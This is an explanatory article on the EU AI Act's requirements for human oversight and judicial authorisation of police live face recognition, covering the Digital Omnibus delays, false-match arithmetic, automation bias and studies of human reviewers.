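# Human oversight and judicial authorisation of remote biometric identification under the EU AI Act

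## What the AI Act regulates and when its rules apply

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It applies to companies and public authorities that develop, sell or use AI systems in the Union. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, but most of its rules take effect later, in stages. In July 2026 the European Parliament and the Council amended it through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the stage that matters most for human oversight.

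The Act requires human checks on the state's use of AI in two places. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively while those systems are in use. Article 5 requires police to have the approval of a judge or an independent authority to identify people in public places by live face recognition or a similar technique. The value of each check depends on whether the person making it can form a judgement or merely signs. The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

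### Prohibited practices and high-risk systems

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) distinguish four tiers of risk. Police biometrics belong to the two upper tiers, while the two lower tiers carry transparency duties or no duties. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority, but they are the fullest official reading of Article 5.

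The top tier consists of the practices that Article 5 prohibits, including certain kinds of social scoring and the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases. Article 5 also prohibits the use of real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces for law enforcement. The German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, in *Prohibited practices*, gives the example of police who install mobile cameras with face recognition in a shopping mall to find wanted people. Police may still use such systems to search for certain victims and missing persons, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects of listed serious crimes, but only if their Member State has passed a law allowing it and they meet the Act's conditions.

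The prohibition covers only use, so a company may lawfully offer a live face recognition system in the EU. A breach occurs only when police, or someone acting for them, use the system without a valid exception. Private use is also outside the prohibition. In the European Commission's example, a mall that uses such a system to look for shoplifters on its own account is not engaged in law enforcement, though data protection law may still prohibit the practice. If the police entrust the mall with the same search, Article 5 prohibits it because shoplifting is not among the exceptions.

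High-risk systems make up the second tier. Their use is lawful if they meet requirements on design and operation. Annex III lists the fields concerned, including biometrics, law enforcement, employment, education and migration. Remote identification from recorded footage falls in this tier, and Article 26(10) adds conditions when police use it.

Where a Member State permits police to use real-time face recognition, the European Commission considers that the high-risk rules apply in addition to the rules on real-time use. A police camera van would then need an authorisation each time it goes out, and its system would also have to satisfy Article 14 on human oversight. The legislators evidently meant the two checks to work together.

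### Provider, deployer, overseer and authorising body

Article 3 of the Act defines the main roles. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority. When a police force buys a face recognition product, the manufacturer is the provider and the force is the deployer. A force that builds its own system and runs it under its own name is both. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the July 2026 amendments did not change these definitions or the rules on police biometrics in Article 5.

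Article 3 does not define the overseer. Article 14, as reproduced by activeMind.legal, refers to the natural persons "to whom human oversight is assigned". Under Article 26(2), which the commentary *EU AI Act human oversight* discusses alongside Article 14, the deployer must assign oversight and ensure that the people assigned have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. In a police force, the overseer might be the officer at the screen when the system reports a match, or a specialist who checks matches before a patrol acts on them.

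The authorising body is a court or an independent administrative authority outside this chain. It decides on the police request, normally before the system starts, but does not operate the system. The provider's instructions for use, which describe what the system can and cannot do, go to the police, as deployer. A judge therefore depends on the police for most information about the system, unless national law or the judge's own questions provide another source.

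### How a system produces a face match

Remote biometric identification means identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a reference database. Cameras on the ceiling of a metro station are remote in this sense, but a ticket gate that a passenger knowingly faces to be let through is not. The Act also separates identification from verification, in which a system compares one face with one stored image to confirm a claimed identity, as an airport e-gate does with a passport photograph. Remote identification can also use voice or gait, but police mostly use faces.

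Software first detects which part of a video frame contains a face. A neural network then turns that part of the image into a template, a list of often several hundred numbers that represents the features of the face. Developers train the network to produce similar templates for pictures of the same person and dissimilar ones for pictures of different people.

Next the system compares the new template with each template in the database and gives each pair a score. For live use, the database is a watch list that the police compile for the occasion or draw from existing records. A common score for templates a and b is the cosine of the angle between them as vectors, s = (a · b) / (|a| |b|), which is closer to 1 the more alike the templates are. The system reports a match if s is at least a threshold t.

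A match means that the similarity between two images reached a threshold that somebody chose. A higher threshold produces fewer false matches but misses more of the people the police are looking for, especially when the light is bad or the photograph on file is old. Article 5 does not set a threshold.

Even a low error rate can produce several false matches when a system compares a large crowd with a long watch list. If M people walk past the camera, the list has N entries, and a comparison between two different people produces a false match with average probability f, the expected number of false matches is about M × N × f. In an invented example with 50,000 passers-by, 1,000 entries and a rate of one in ten million, the system makes 50 million comparisons and wrongly matches five innocent people on average. If it also finds one wanted person, five of the six matches are wrong. With ten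 entries instead of 1,000, the expected number of false matches falls to 0.05, or one in twenty such deployments. The formula holds for any system, so a judge has a practical reason to ask how long the list is.

The rate f also varies between groups of people. Recital 32 of the Act, which the European Commission cites, warns of biased results, particularly with regard to age, ethnicity, race, sex or disabilities. The average rate can be low even when one group bears most of the errors.

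### Real-time and retrospective identification

Real-time identification means that capture, comparison and identification all happen without significant delay. The definition includes short delays, so that police cannot escape the rules by briefly pausing the feed. Retrospective identification, which the Act calls "post-remote", covers all other remote biometric identification. It uses material recorded before the search, such as stored camera footage or pictures from a private phone, according to Recital 17 of the Act as reproduced by DATUREX, a German data protection firm.

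The European Commission illustrates the difference with a concert. A system that screens all visitors as they arrive is real-time. If cameras merely film the visitors, an incident occurs, and police run the footage through an identification system after the concert, the use is retrospective. The Act does not define a significant delay, but the Commission considers a delay significant at least once the person has probably left the place where the camera recorded them. The same equipment can increasingly do both, so the classification depends on timing, not on the product. An officer who covertly photographs someone with a phone and immediately searches a database may fall under the prohibition, depending on the circumstances.

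An officer who receives a live match may have minutes to decide whether to stop someone, while an investigator with stored footage can compare the images at length and look for other evidence. Recital 32 cites the limited opportunity for further checks as one reason for treating live use more strictly.

### The calendar

Article 5 has applied since 2 February 2025. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026 (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The new date for Annex III systems is 2 December 2027.

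| Date | What takes effect |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Article 5, including the authorisation requirement for real-time police use |
| 2 August 2025 | Penalties and the rules on enforcement authorities |
| 2 August 2026 | Remaining rules that the Omnibus did not postpone, mainly on transparency |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for Annex III systems, including Articles 14, 26 and 27 |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products |
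| 2 August 2030 | Compliance deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The legislators said they delayed the rules because technical standards and national supervisory authorities were late, which would have made compliance much more expensive. The European Commission had proposed a flexible start date that depended on its later deciding that the standards were ready. Parliament and Council rejected that and set fixed dates in the law, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

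Under the amended Article 111(2), the high-risk rules apply to a system placed on the market or put into service before the relevant starting date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Under Recital 39, if a manufacturer lawfully sells one unit of a model before 2 December 2027, later units of the same unchanged model get the same grace period. It seems to follow that a police force could buy such a face recognition system in 2029 and not have to comply with Article 14 until August 2030.

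AI components of the EU's own large databases have a separate compliance deadline of 31 December 2030 if they were in service before 2 August 2027, under Article 111(1) as it appears in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. These databases include the Schengen Information System, which police and border authorities share and which the European Commission mentions as a possible reference database for finding missing persons.

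None of this grace extends to Article 5. Its prohibition and its authorisation requirement cover old and new systems alike.

### Authorisation without Article 14

As a result, police may now need a judge's approval to use a system to which Article 14 does not yet apply. The judge must be satisfied that the use is necessary and proportionate. But the Act does not yet require the manufacturer to build the system so that an officer can understand its limits and overrule it, or the police force to give that officer the training and authority that Article 26 will require. Under the original timetable, this gap would have lasted eighteen months. It will now last two years and ten months for new systems and up to five and a half years for some older ones.

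Some safeguards apply before the high-risk rules begin. Article 5 forbids basing any decision that has an adverse legal effect solely on the system's output. It also makes a fundamental rights impact assessment a condition of authorisation, although Article 27, which governs these assessments, is among the postponed provisions. The European Commission concluded in 2025 that police must carry out the assessment even before the high-risk rules begin. It also said the assessment should describe the system's accuracy, the role of the person who verifies the output, and the relevant considerations under Articles 14 and 26. The Commission expected the high-risk rules to begin in August 2026, but its reasoning applies equally to the longer delay. EU data protection law for the police also continues to apply.

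These substitutes are weaker than the postponed rules. A police force can describe its oversight arrangements in an assessment even if the manufacturer has built nothing to support them, and the Commission's advice on what to describe is not binding. The Omnibus also softened Article 4, the one general duty on staff knowledge that already applies. Article 4 used to require providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, as far as possible, a sufficient level of AI literacy. They must now take measures to support the development of AI literacy, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

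The gap is wider for recorded footage, because the conditions in Article 26(10) take effect only when the other high-risk rules do. Until then, the AI Act does not require police to get authorisation to search stored video, though national law may.

### Informed and formal review

A signature on an authorisation, or a click that confirms a match, proves that a person took part but not what information that person had. *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on a forum hosted by the European Commission, illustrates this distinction with a medical case. A clinician overrides a confident AI recommendation, and six months later the hospital has to show what the clinician saw, which confidence score the system displayed, which version of the model produced it, and whether the clinician could intervene.

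Four questions test a police overseer or a judge in the same way:

1. What does the reviewer see about the case?
2. What does the reviewer learn about the system's reliability?
3. Does the reviewer have the skill and the time to judge both?
4. Does a refusal take effect?

Review is informed when the reviewer has the relevant evidence on the case and the system, can assess it, and has the power to refuse. It is formal when it follows the procedure but does not meet all of those conditions. Formal review still leaves a record and names someone who must answer for the decision, but it gives little protection against a mistaken request or a false match, because the reviewer has no good means of catching either.

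The questions apply differently to the overseer and the judge. The overseer reviews the pair of images and whatever else the police know about the person in front of the camera, and if the overseer refuses, no patrol stops that person. The judge reviews the reason for the search, its place and duration, and the watch list, and if the judge refuses, the cameras stay off or are switched off.

The European Commission gives the example of a man wanted for drug trafficking under a European Arrest Warrant, whom police have reason to expect at a city festival. One judge might have an afternoon to read the warrant, the grounds for expecting him there, a watch list with a single entry and the system's false match rate at the chosen threshold. Another might be sent a form late at night that states the search is necessary and proportionate. If both approve, their authorisations may look identical on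 file.

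## What Article 14 requires an overseer to be able to do

Once the cameras are running at the festival, an officer decides what to do with each match, and the judge who approved the search takes no part. Article 14 of the AI Act sets out what that officer must be able to do. Its first four paragraphs cover every high-risk system, from software that marks exams to police face recognition, so they do not mention watch lists, thresholds or patrols. An operator of face identification has to work out its specific needs from their general wording.

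### Effective oversight during use

Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, which includes the July 2026 amendments, Article 14(1) requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them during the period in which they are in use. The design must include appropriate human-machine interface tools. The Act does not define "effectively" or specify whether the period of use means the moment when a match appears or the years for which a police force keeps the product.

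Under Article 14(2), human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, whether they arise from the system's intended purpose or from reasonably foreseeable misuse. The provider defines the intended purpose, and under Article 3 its sales materials count as part of that definition. A provider that advertises its product for crowded stations therefore has to plan for oversight there. Foreseeable misuse might include an officer searching with a blurred picture although the instructions exclude it.

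Under the same paragraph, oversight matters most where risks persist despite the Act's other requirements, such as those on accuracy and data quality. The legislators treated it as a way to deal with the errors that remain in a well-made system, and a manufacturer cannot use it to avoid those other requirements. In draft guidelines of May 2026, summarised in Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, the Commission took the view that human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk.

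Article 14(3) requires oversight measures to be commensurate with the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. The provider can build measures into the product where technically feasible, such as software that sends nothing to patrols until an operator has confirmed the match. It can also identify measures for the deployer to carry out, such as a limit on how long an operator watches the screen without a break. The provider may use "either one or both" kinds, so it could in principle leave much of the work to the police, provided that it identifies the measures before the sale and that they are adequate to the risk.

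Under Recital 73, the system should, where appropriate, respond to its human operator and have operational constraints that it cannot override. It should also have mechanisms that guide and inform the overseer about whether, when and how to intervene. A face recognition system that lowered its own match threshold when it found too few people would not satisfy the recital on constraints, and one that displayed a match without the two images would not satisfy it on information. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not impose duties of their own.

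### Knowing what the system can and cannot do

Article 14(4) lists five abilities, and the provider must supply the system so that overseers can exercise each of them "as appropriate and proportionate". Point (a) is the ability to understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations and to monitor its operation, including for anomalies and unexpected performance. A police operator needs to know that an old photograph on the watch list gives worse results, that faces turned towards a phone are hard to match, and whether the system makes more mistakes with some groups of people than with others. The operator does not need to know how engineers train a neural network.

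Article 13 requires the provider to supply much of this information in instructions for use that are clear and comprehensible to deployers. The instructions must state the system's intended purpose, the accuracy that the provider has tested and that users can expect, and any known circumstances that may affect that accuracy. Where appropriate, they must also give the system's performance for specific groups of people and specifications for the input data. They must describe the oversight measures under Article 14, including technical measures that help people interpret the output.

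The manufacturer gives these instructions to the force rather than to its operators. If the force filed a good manual at headquarters and gave its operators a one-page summary without error rates, the manufacturer would still have met its duty to inform.

To monitor the system, an overseer also needs to know how many false matches to expect. Suppose the manufacturer's figures imply about five in a day's crowd, and the screen shows forty by noon. A camera may have slipped, a colleague may have lowered the threshold, or one poor photograph on the watch list may resemble many people. An operator who does not know the expected number has no reason to suspect any of this. The screen also needs to show how many faces the system is processing. Otherwise, when there are no matches, the operator cannot tell whether no wanted person has passed or the software is not detecting faces at all.

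*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), published by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, lists several flawed assumptions about automated systems, including that they will operate within predetermined conditions and that they will hand control to a person when a case is unusual. Neither assumption is justified for face recognition. Unless the manufacturer has added a check on image quality, the software can compare a rain-blurred face with the watch list and return a score as it would for a clear image.

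Under point (b), an overseer must be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely automatically or too much on a system's output. The Act mentions this bias particularly for systems that provide information or recommendations for human decisions, as face-matching systems do. An operator would need a warning at the moment of decision and some practice with convincing but wrong matches. In its guideline on human oversight, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), proposes a "forced error" mode for that practice. The provider builds in the mode, which deliberately produces some wrong outputs, and the deployer uses it to see whether staff notice them. AESIA would confine the mode to test environments, since a planted error in live use could lead staff to make a real one.

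### Interpreting a match in a crowd of 50,000

Point (c) is the ability to interpret the output correctly, taking into account the interpretation tools and methods available. For face identification, this means knowing how likely a match is to be right, which the overseer cannot work out from the system's accuracy figures alone.

Take a hypothetical festival with 50,000 passers-by, one of whom is on the watch list. The system detects a wanted person 90% of the time and produces one false match per 10,000 faces. On average the system then finds 0.9 wanted people and wrongly matches 49,999 / 10,000, or about 5, innocent ones. The share of matches that are right is

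0.9 / (0.9 + 5.0) ≈ 15%.

The chance that a reported match is the wanted person depends partly on how many innocent people walk past the system. An officer who has read that the system correctly ignores 99.99% of innocent people could easily overlook this and take a match to be 99.99% certain. The 99.99% is only the chance that the system reports no match when an innocent person walks past. An officer could also misread a similarity score of 0.92 as a 92% probability that the match is correct.

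The figure of 15% changes a great deal with the circumstances, as these variants of the same invented example show.

| Situation | Expected correct matches | Expected false matches | Share of matches that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 passers-by, wanted person present | 0.9 | 5.0 | 15% |
| Same crowd, but only an even chance that the person comes | 0.45 | 5.0 | 8% |
| Higher threshold: 80% detection, one false match per 100,000 faces | 0.8 | 0.5 | 62% |
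| Original threshold, but one entrance with 500 passers-by | 0.9 | 0.05 | 95% |

A match at the single entrance is far more likely to be right than a match with the same score in the main crowd. An operator therefore needs information from both the manufacturer and the police to interpret a match correctly. The manufacturer can measure the detection rate and the false match rate in tests, although performance on a dark street may differ. Only the police know how large the crowd is and how good their reasons are for expecting the person there.

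A well-designed interface could show, next to each match, how many false matches to expect given the crowd size and watchlist length entered by the police force. AESIA suggests three general aids to interpretation: information that runs from the overall picture to the individual case, language suited to the reader, and counterfactual explanations, which show what would have changed the result. For a face match, a useful counterfactual would show whether the two images would still have matched at a stricter threshold.

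A match that is right 15% of the time is still informative, because the chance that any given passer-by was the wanted person was one in 50,000 before the match. It justifies a careful look at the two images, but hardly an arrest. Suppose the operator correctly dismisses four of the five false matches and keeps the true one whenever it appears. The share of correct matches among those left rises to 0.9 / 1.9, or about 47%, so even with a good operator, more than half of the people patrols approach would be the wrong ones.

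### Disregarding a match and stopping the system

Under point (d), the overseer must be able to decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. In face identification, the operator mostly needs a way to mark a match as "not the same person" before anyone acts on it. Reversing an output is harder because an operator can cancel an alert but cannot undo a stop that officers have already made in front of a crowd.

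The operator's place in the process matters more than a stop button. If the software sends matches straight to patrols' phones while an operator reviews them in parallel, the operator may dismiss a match only after the patrol has found the person. AESIA distinguishes between a human in the loop, who validates each action before it takes effect, and a human on the loop, who reviews automated actions afterwards. It generally recommends a human in the loop for high-risk uses, because effects on fundamental rights can be hard to reverse.

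The overseer also needs permission to disregard the system's output. If a police force made overseers explain every dismissed match to a superior, but not confirmed ones, its rules would discourage them from dismissing matches even though the software allowed it. Article 26(2) addresses this by requiring the deployer to give the overseer authority and support, which the manufacturer cannot provide.

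Records can show whether operators use this freedom. AESIA advises that the system log both its proposal and the person's final decision. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to keep automatically generated logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. If only about 15% of matches are right, a log showing that operators confirmed nearly all of them would be strong evidence that the operators were not assessing the matches.

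Point (e) is the ability to intervene in the system's operation or halt it in a safe state, through a stop button or a similar procedure. The term "safe state" suits machines that could injure someone. Switching off face recognition seldom endangers anyone directly, but patrols may still be looking for a person the system reported a minute earlier. A useful stop procedure for police would therefore halt the matching and withdraw unconfirmed alerts. AESIA adds that the organisation needs a continuity plan for working without the system. An operator will hesitate to switch the system off if the force has no other way to search for a missing child.

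The operator also needs to know when to use the stop button. Article 26(5) requires deployers to monitor the system on the basis of the instructions for use. If they have reason to consider that using it as instructed may present a risk as defined in the Act, they must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. Police need not disclose sensitive operational data when they report. To meet this duty, a force has to tell its operators which signs to act on, such as a sudden rise in false matches for one group of people, and whom to call.

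### "As appropriate and proportionate"

The phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" in Article 14(4) qualifies all five abilities. It can be read to mean that every overseer gets all five, in the depth and form that suit the task. A short warning about image quality may help an operator at a live camera more than a technical report, while a specialist who examines stored images can use much more detail.

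A provider might instead argue that the phrase allows it to leave out an ability. That seems reasonable for some products, since a stop button adds little to a program that returns one result and then ends, but the argument is weak for live face identification. Article 14(3) ties oversight to risk, autonomy and context, and a false match can lead police to stop an innocent person in public within minutes. Showing an expected number of false matches is a small burden by comparison. The phrase still leaves room for dispute about how much the provider must offer, and it gives the provider some defence if a regulator later asks for more.

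### Who must make sure that the overseer understands

Article 14 requires the provider to make it possible for the overseer to understand the system. If the manual explains false matches in terms that a trained officer can follow, and the screen presents the relevant information, the provider has complied even if nobody at the police station reads either. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, note the same limit for automation bias, where providers must enable awareness, and call the division of responsibility between providers and deployers asymmetric. However, the overseer must be "enabled" to understand, and a provider who supplies figures that only an engineer could interpret has not done that for a police officer.

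The deployer's duty goes further, because Article 26(2) requires the force to assign oversight to people who "have" the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support. Offering a course is therefore not enough if the officer finishes it without the competence for the job. Recital 91 supports this reading, since it calls on deployers to ensure that these people have the necessary competence, in particular an adequate level of AI literacy.

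Article 26(2) does not define "necessary" or require an examination, a certificate or a refresher course, and Article 26(3) preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources and activities. Article 26(2) also concerns the person's general fitness for the role. An officer can be competent when assigned and still misread a match at the end of a long shift. The word "support" could cover adequate staffing and time, but the Act does not say so.

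In a hypothetical case, an operator reads a score of 0.92 as a 92% probability that two faces match and sends a patrol to stop an innocent man. The manual explained the score clearly, and the operator had attended a half-day course that mentioned it. The manufacturer has probably done its duty. The police force is in breach only if the authority can show that the operator lacked the necessary competence, and the force can cite the course as evidence of competence. No provision required anyone to check beforehand whether the operator understood the score.

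Supervisors would also have trouble checking whether oversight is effective. An inspector can establish that a product has a stop button and that a police force keeps training records, but *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) presents effective oversight under Article 14 as a key example of a requirement that traditional compliance testing cannot easily address. The difficulty extends beyond Europe, since Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa already have similar but less specific rules on human involvement.

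Article 4 might have closed part of this gap, but since the July 2026 amendment it requires only measures that support AI literacy, not a sufficient level of it. Recital 8 of the Digital Omnibus justifies the change by citing stakeholder reports that a strict duty did not suit every kind of organisation, and data indicating that it placed an extra burden on smaller enterprises in particular. Neither reason applies well to a police force that runs face recognition, but the amended duty is the same for police forces and smaller enterprises.

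The Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply, and the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which brings together the Member States, must adopt recommendations with common objectives. According to Mondaq's *Council Of The EU Gives AI Omnibus Final Green Light*, organisations should document their training programmes but need not certify individuals' competence.

The amendment does not change the wording of Article 26(2), and it should not lower the standard for overseers once that provision applies in December 2027. Until then, a police force may well satisfy Article 4 by sending its operators a short video on AI.

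### The Spanish guideline and the European standards

AESIA comes closest to requiring proof of understanding, recommending that training for people who work with a high-risk system include an evaluation of whether they have absorbed the content. The forced-error test goes further by measuring what staff do when the system is wrong, rather than what they remember from a course. For police, a realistic version would mix pictures of lookalikes into a training exercise and record how many each operator rejected.

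The guideline is not binding. AESIA developed it with participants in Spain's pilot regulatory sandbox, a scheme for testing the rules under supervision, and revised it in December 2025, before the Omnibus. Its worked examples are an insulin pump and a system that proposes aid payments to families, so police have to adapt its advice. It could also mislead them about which searches the rules cover. AESIA describes a search against a comprehensive database as biometric identification and a search against a limited, preselected set as biometric "recognition", and it applies the Act's rules to identification. But the definition in Article 3 sets no minimum database size, so comparing a crowd with a watch list of ten people is identification, and the oversight rules apply to it.

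Technical standards may have more practical influence on manufacturers. At the Commission's request, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing harmonised standards for the Act. According to the request, once the EU's Official Journal has published a standard's reference, authorities presume that a system following the standard meets the requirements it covers. Following a standard is voluntary, but this presumption gives manufacturers a reason to follow one.

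In February 2026, a single draft still covered logging, transparency and human oversight, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). The committee later split the draft and moved human oversight into a separate document, prEN 18229-3. Its contents list, in *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) from the German standards body DIN, includes clauses on retrospective review, intervention after an alert and continuous monitoring, which suggests that the drafters interpret "the period of use" broadly. The draft treats disregarding, overriding and reversing an output as separate functions.

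Several clauses address problems that Article 14 leaves open: the time available to react, overload, testing for automation bias, training material, and when a provider may leave a measure to the deployer. A separate part covers remote biometric identification, including the competence of reviewers and technical measures to prevent unreviewed outputs.

The British standards body BSI, in its notice *AI trustworthiness framework*, describes the draft as primarily for organisations in any sector that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. A police force that buys its system will get better tools if the manufacturer follows the standard. But the presumption concerns the requirements for the system in Articles 9 to 15, so it will not show that the force has trained its staff as Article 26 requires.

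The standard is also late. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced exceptional measures, including a small drafting group for the six most delayed texts, to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026. DIN published the draft oversight standard on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists it as still under development.

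The only standard cited in the Official Journal so far is EN 18286, which covers quality management under Article 17, not human oversight under Article 14. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) describes it as the first harmonised standard for the Act. ETUC reported that the draft drew 1,288 comments and failed to win enough votes in the consultation that closed in January 2026. CEN and CENELEC nevertheless adopted it on 12 July, and according to Digital Policy Alert it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October.

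If the oversight standard took as long after its own consultation, the Official Journal would cite it in about June 2027. Manufacturers would then have less than six months before Article 14 begins to apply to new police systems. The law fixes that start date, so a further delay to the standard would not move it.

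## Automation bias as a legal duty and what experiments show

Article 14(4)(b), on awareness of automation bias, may be the first EU provision to explicitly mention a cognitive bias (a systematic error in human thinking). Laux and Ruschemeier, writing in July 2025, know of no earlier one. Providers need to know what this duty demands because they risk a substantial fine if they breach Article 14. It also matters whether awareness of the bias helps an officer reject a convincing but wrong match.

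### Why the Act mentions only this bias

The drafting history gives little explanation for the Act's reference to automation bias, which was already in the Commission's proposal of April 2021. The fullest reasoning that Laux and Ruschemeier found is in an opinion of the European Parliament, which warned that people may trust AI more than their own judgement and referred to experiments in which keeping a person in the loop let a system grow beyond its supporting role. The final recitals omit this explanation.

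Overseers are also prone to confirmation bias, which leads people to favour evidence for what they already believe, and algorithm aversion, which leads them to trust a program less than a person even when the program is more accurate. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the legislators may have preferred to tolerate human mistakes as long as these do not shift the decision to a machine.

For face recognition, that preference is easy to defend up to a point. An officer who wrongly accepts a match stops an innocent person, while one who wrongly dismisses a match leaves the police where they would have been without the system. But if the wanted person is planning an attack, dismissing the match can lead to deaths. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that the one-sided duty may encourage providers to design systems that make users distrust them, for example by marking every result as doubtful.

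### What "awareness" demands, and of whom

Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, so Laux and Ruschemeier think providers must assess whether their measures actually make overseers aware of automation bias. They reject the reading that one paragraph in the manual is enough, and see a serious risk that manufacturers will adopt it. The duty is still narrow because it covers only awareness. The Act does not ask providers for measures such as a lighter workload, which can reduce automation bias without making anyone more aware of it. Laux and Ruschemeier think the modest wording may reflect researchers' uncertainty about the causes of automation bias and how to remedy it.

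The duty also falls on the manufacturer, which has less influence over automation bias than the police force. Psychologists explain the bias mainly as misplaced attention. It depends on the operator's tiredness, conscientiousness and training, the workload, the difficulty of the task, whether the operator has to answer for the outcome, and the design of the screen. The manufacturer controls the screen and the instructions, and the police force controls most of the rest. Yet Article 26(2), which sets out the force's duties towards overseers, does not mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the "necessary" competence, training and support it requires should be interpreted in the light of Article 14, so that the force must also make its overseers aware of the bias. This reading is plausible, but neither article applies yet, so courts are unlikely to confirm it soon.

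Proving a breach would be hard. If an operator confirms a wrong match and a patrol stops an innocent woman, she may look so much like the wanted person that a careful operator without a computer would have made the same mistake. A single decision rarely reveals a bias, because psychologists infer bias from many decisions, usually in an experiment. Repeating a police force's whole review process as an experiment would be slow and expensive, and no standard test for automation bias exists. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine what the force told its operators and how quickly they confirmed matches. The experts would need time-stamped logs to do this.

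They also point out that nobody can call a decision biased without knowing what the right decision was. In recruitment, people disagree about what a fair choice would have been, but face identification has a right answer, which officers can usually establish by checking the identity of the person they stop. Officers don't stop people whose matches the operator dismissed, so a police force can count the wrong matches its operators accepted but hardly ever the right ones they rejected.

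Complying with Article 14 would not settle whether a decision counts as automated under data protection law. In its SCHUFA judgment on credit scoring, the EU's Court of Justice treated a score as an automated decision because the lender's final decision depended decisively on it, although a person formally made that decision. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a decision can count as automated under the General Data Protection Regulation even when the overseer is fully aware of automation bias.

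### Police operators in London

The best-known field evidence on police operators comes from a study of live face recognition in London, *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial* (Fussey and Murray, 2019). Only eight of 42 matches were correct, according to *Police urged to axe facial recognition* (Forrest, 2019). Officers judged matches to be correct at three times the true rate, according to *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021), which draws on Fussey and Murray's research.

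Face recognition algorithms have improved greatly since then, so the share of wrong matches in London is a poor guide to a current system. The officers' overconfidence is more relevant, but the trial could not show whether they trusted the computer too much or were bad at comparing strangers' faces. Later experiments have examined the two problems separately.

### Comparing faces without the computer's answer

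Even in good conditions, people make mistakes in about 20% to 30% of cases when deciding whether two photographs show the same stranger, according to *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025). Professionals who check faces at work often do no better, although highly trained facial examiners do.

*Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026) tested 801 volunteers without face-comparison training, using pairs of different people that each of four commercial algorithms had wrongly matched. Each volunteer judged twelve pairs, nine of different people and three of the same person. The volunteers did not see the algorithms' decisions, so the results measure skill at comparing faces, not automation bias.

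The volunteers wrongly accepted 8.5% of the false matches at the loosest security setting and 21% at the strictest. A strict threshold removes the easy errors and leaves pairs of people who look alike, so an officer has a harder task with each remaining match. It is still safer overall, because the algorithm's false match rate fell about a hundredfold between the two settings while the reviewers' error rate rose about two and a half times. Roughly forty times fewer errors would therefore get past both the algorithm and the reviewers.

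At the strictest setting, the reviewers also did almost twice as badly with some algorithms as with others, even though the algorithms were about equally accurate. A police force could therefore choose a product with excellent test results and unknowingly make its operators' work harder.

The volunteers recognised only 67% of the true pairs, so they would have let the wanted person go one time in three. At the strictest setting they rejected false matches about as well as the hypothetical operator at the festival, but that operator never dismissed a true match. The researchers acknowledge that showing three times as many non-matching pairs as true ones may have made the volunteers more inclined to answer "different". However, all the photographs were sharp and frontal, which police footage seldom is.

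### Comparing faces with the computer's answer

Hua and colleagues studied people who do see the computer's answer. They showed 129 participants 78 pairs of faces, each for two, five or ten seconds. Participants gave their own answer, then saw the answer of a simulated recognition system and could change theirs. The researchers truthfully told them that the system would be right 92.3% of the time.

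With this help, average accuracy rose from 65.3% to 78.9%. The system alone would have scored 92.3%. Participants erred in two ways. They followed some of the system's mistakes, abandoning a correct answer in 138 of the 774 cases in which it was wrong. They did this in a third of the cases in which they had been guessing, but in 7% of those in which they had felt certain. They also contradicted the system when it was right. Of all final answers, 21.1% were wrong, and the system's errors could account for at most 7.7 percentage points, so participants went against at least one in seven of its correct answers.

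The overall score counts these two errors equally, but their consequences differ in police work. Accepting a wrong match leads police to stop the wrong person, while rejecting a correct match out of distrust makes them miss the suspect they were searching for. A reviewer can make the system less accurate overall and still protect innocent people, so the finding that the computer does better alone does not show that review is useless.

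The wording on the screen also affects how people judge faces. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, used a system that judged all 160 face pairs correctly. One group saw the system's similarity score and another saw only "match" or "mismatch". Both groups were equally accurate, and no participant reached the system's 100%. The group that saw only the label leaned towards "match" and was overconfident about difficult pairs. A police interface that shows only an alert may therefore make operators overconfident.

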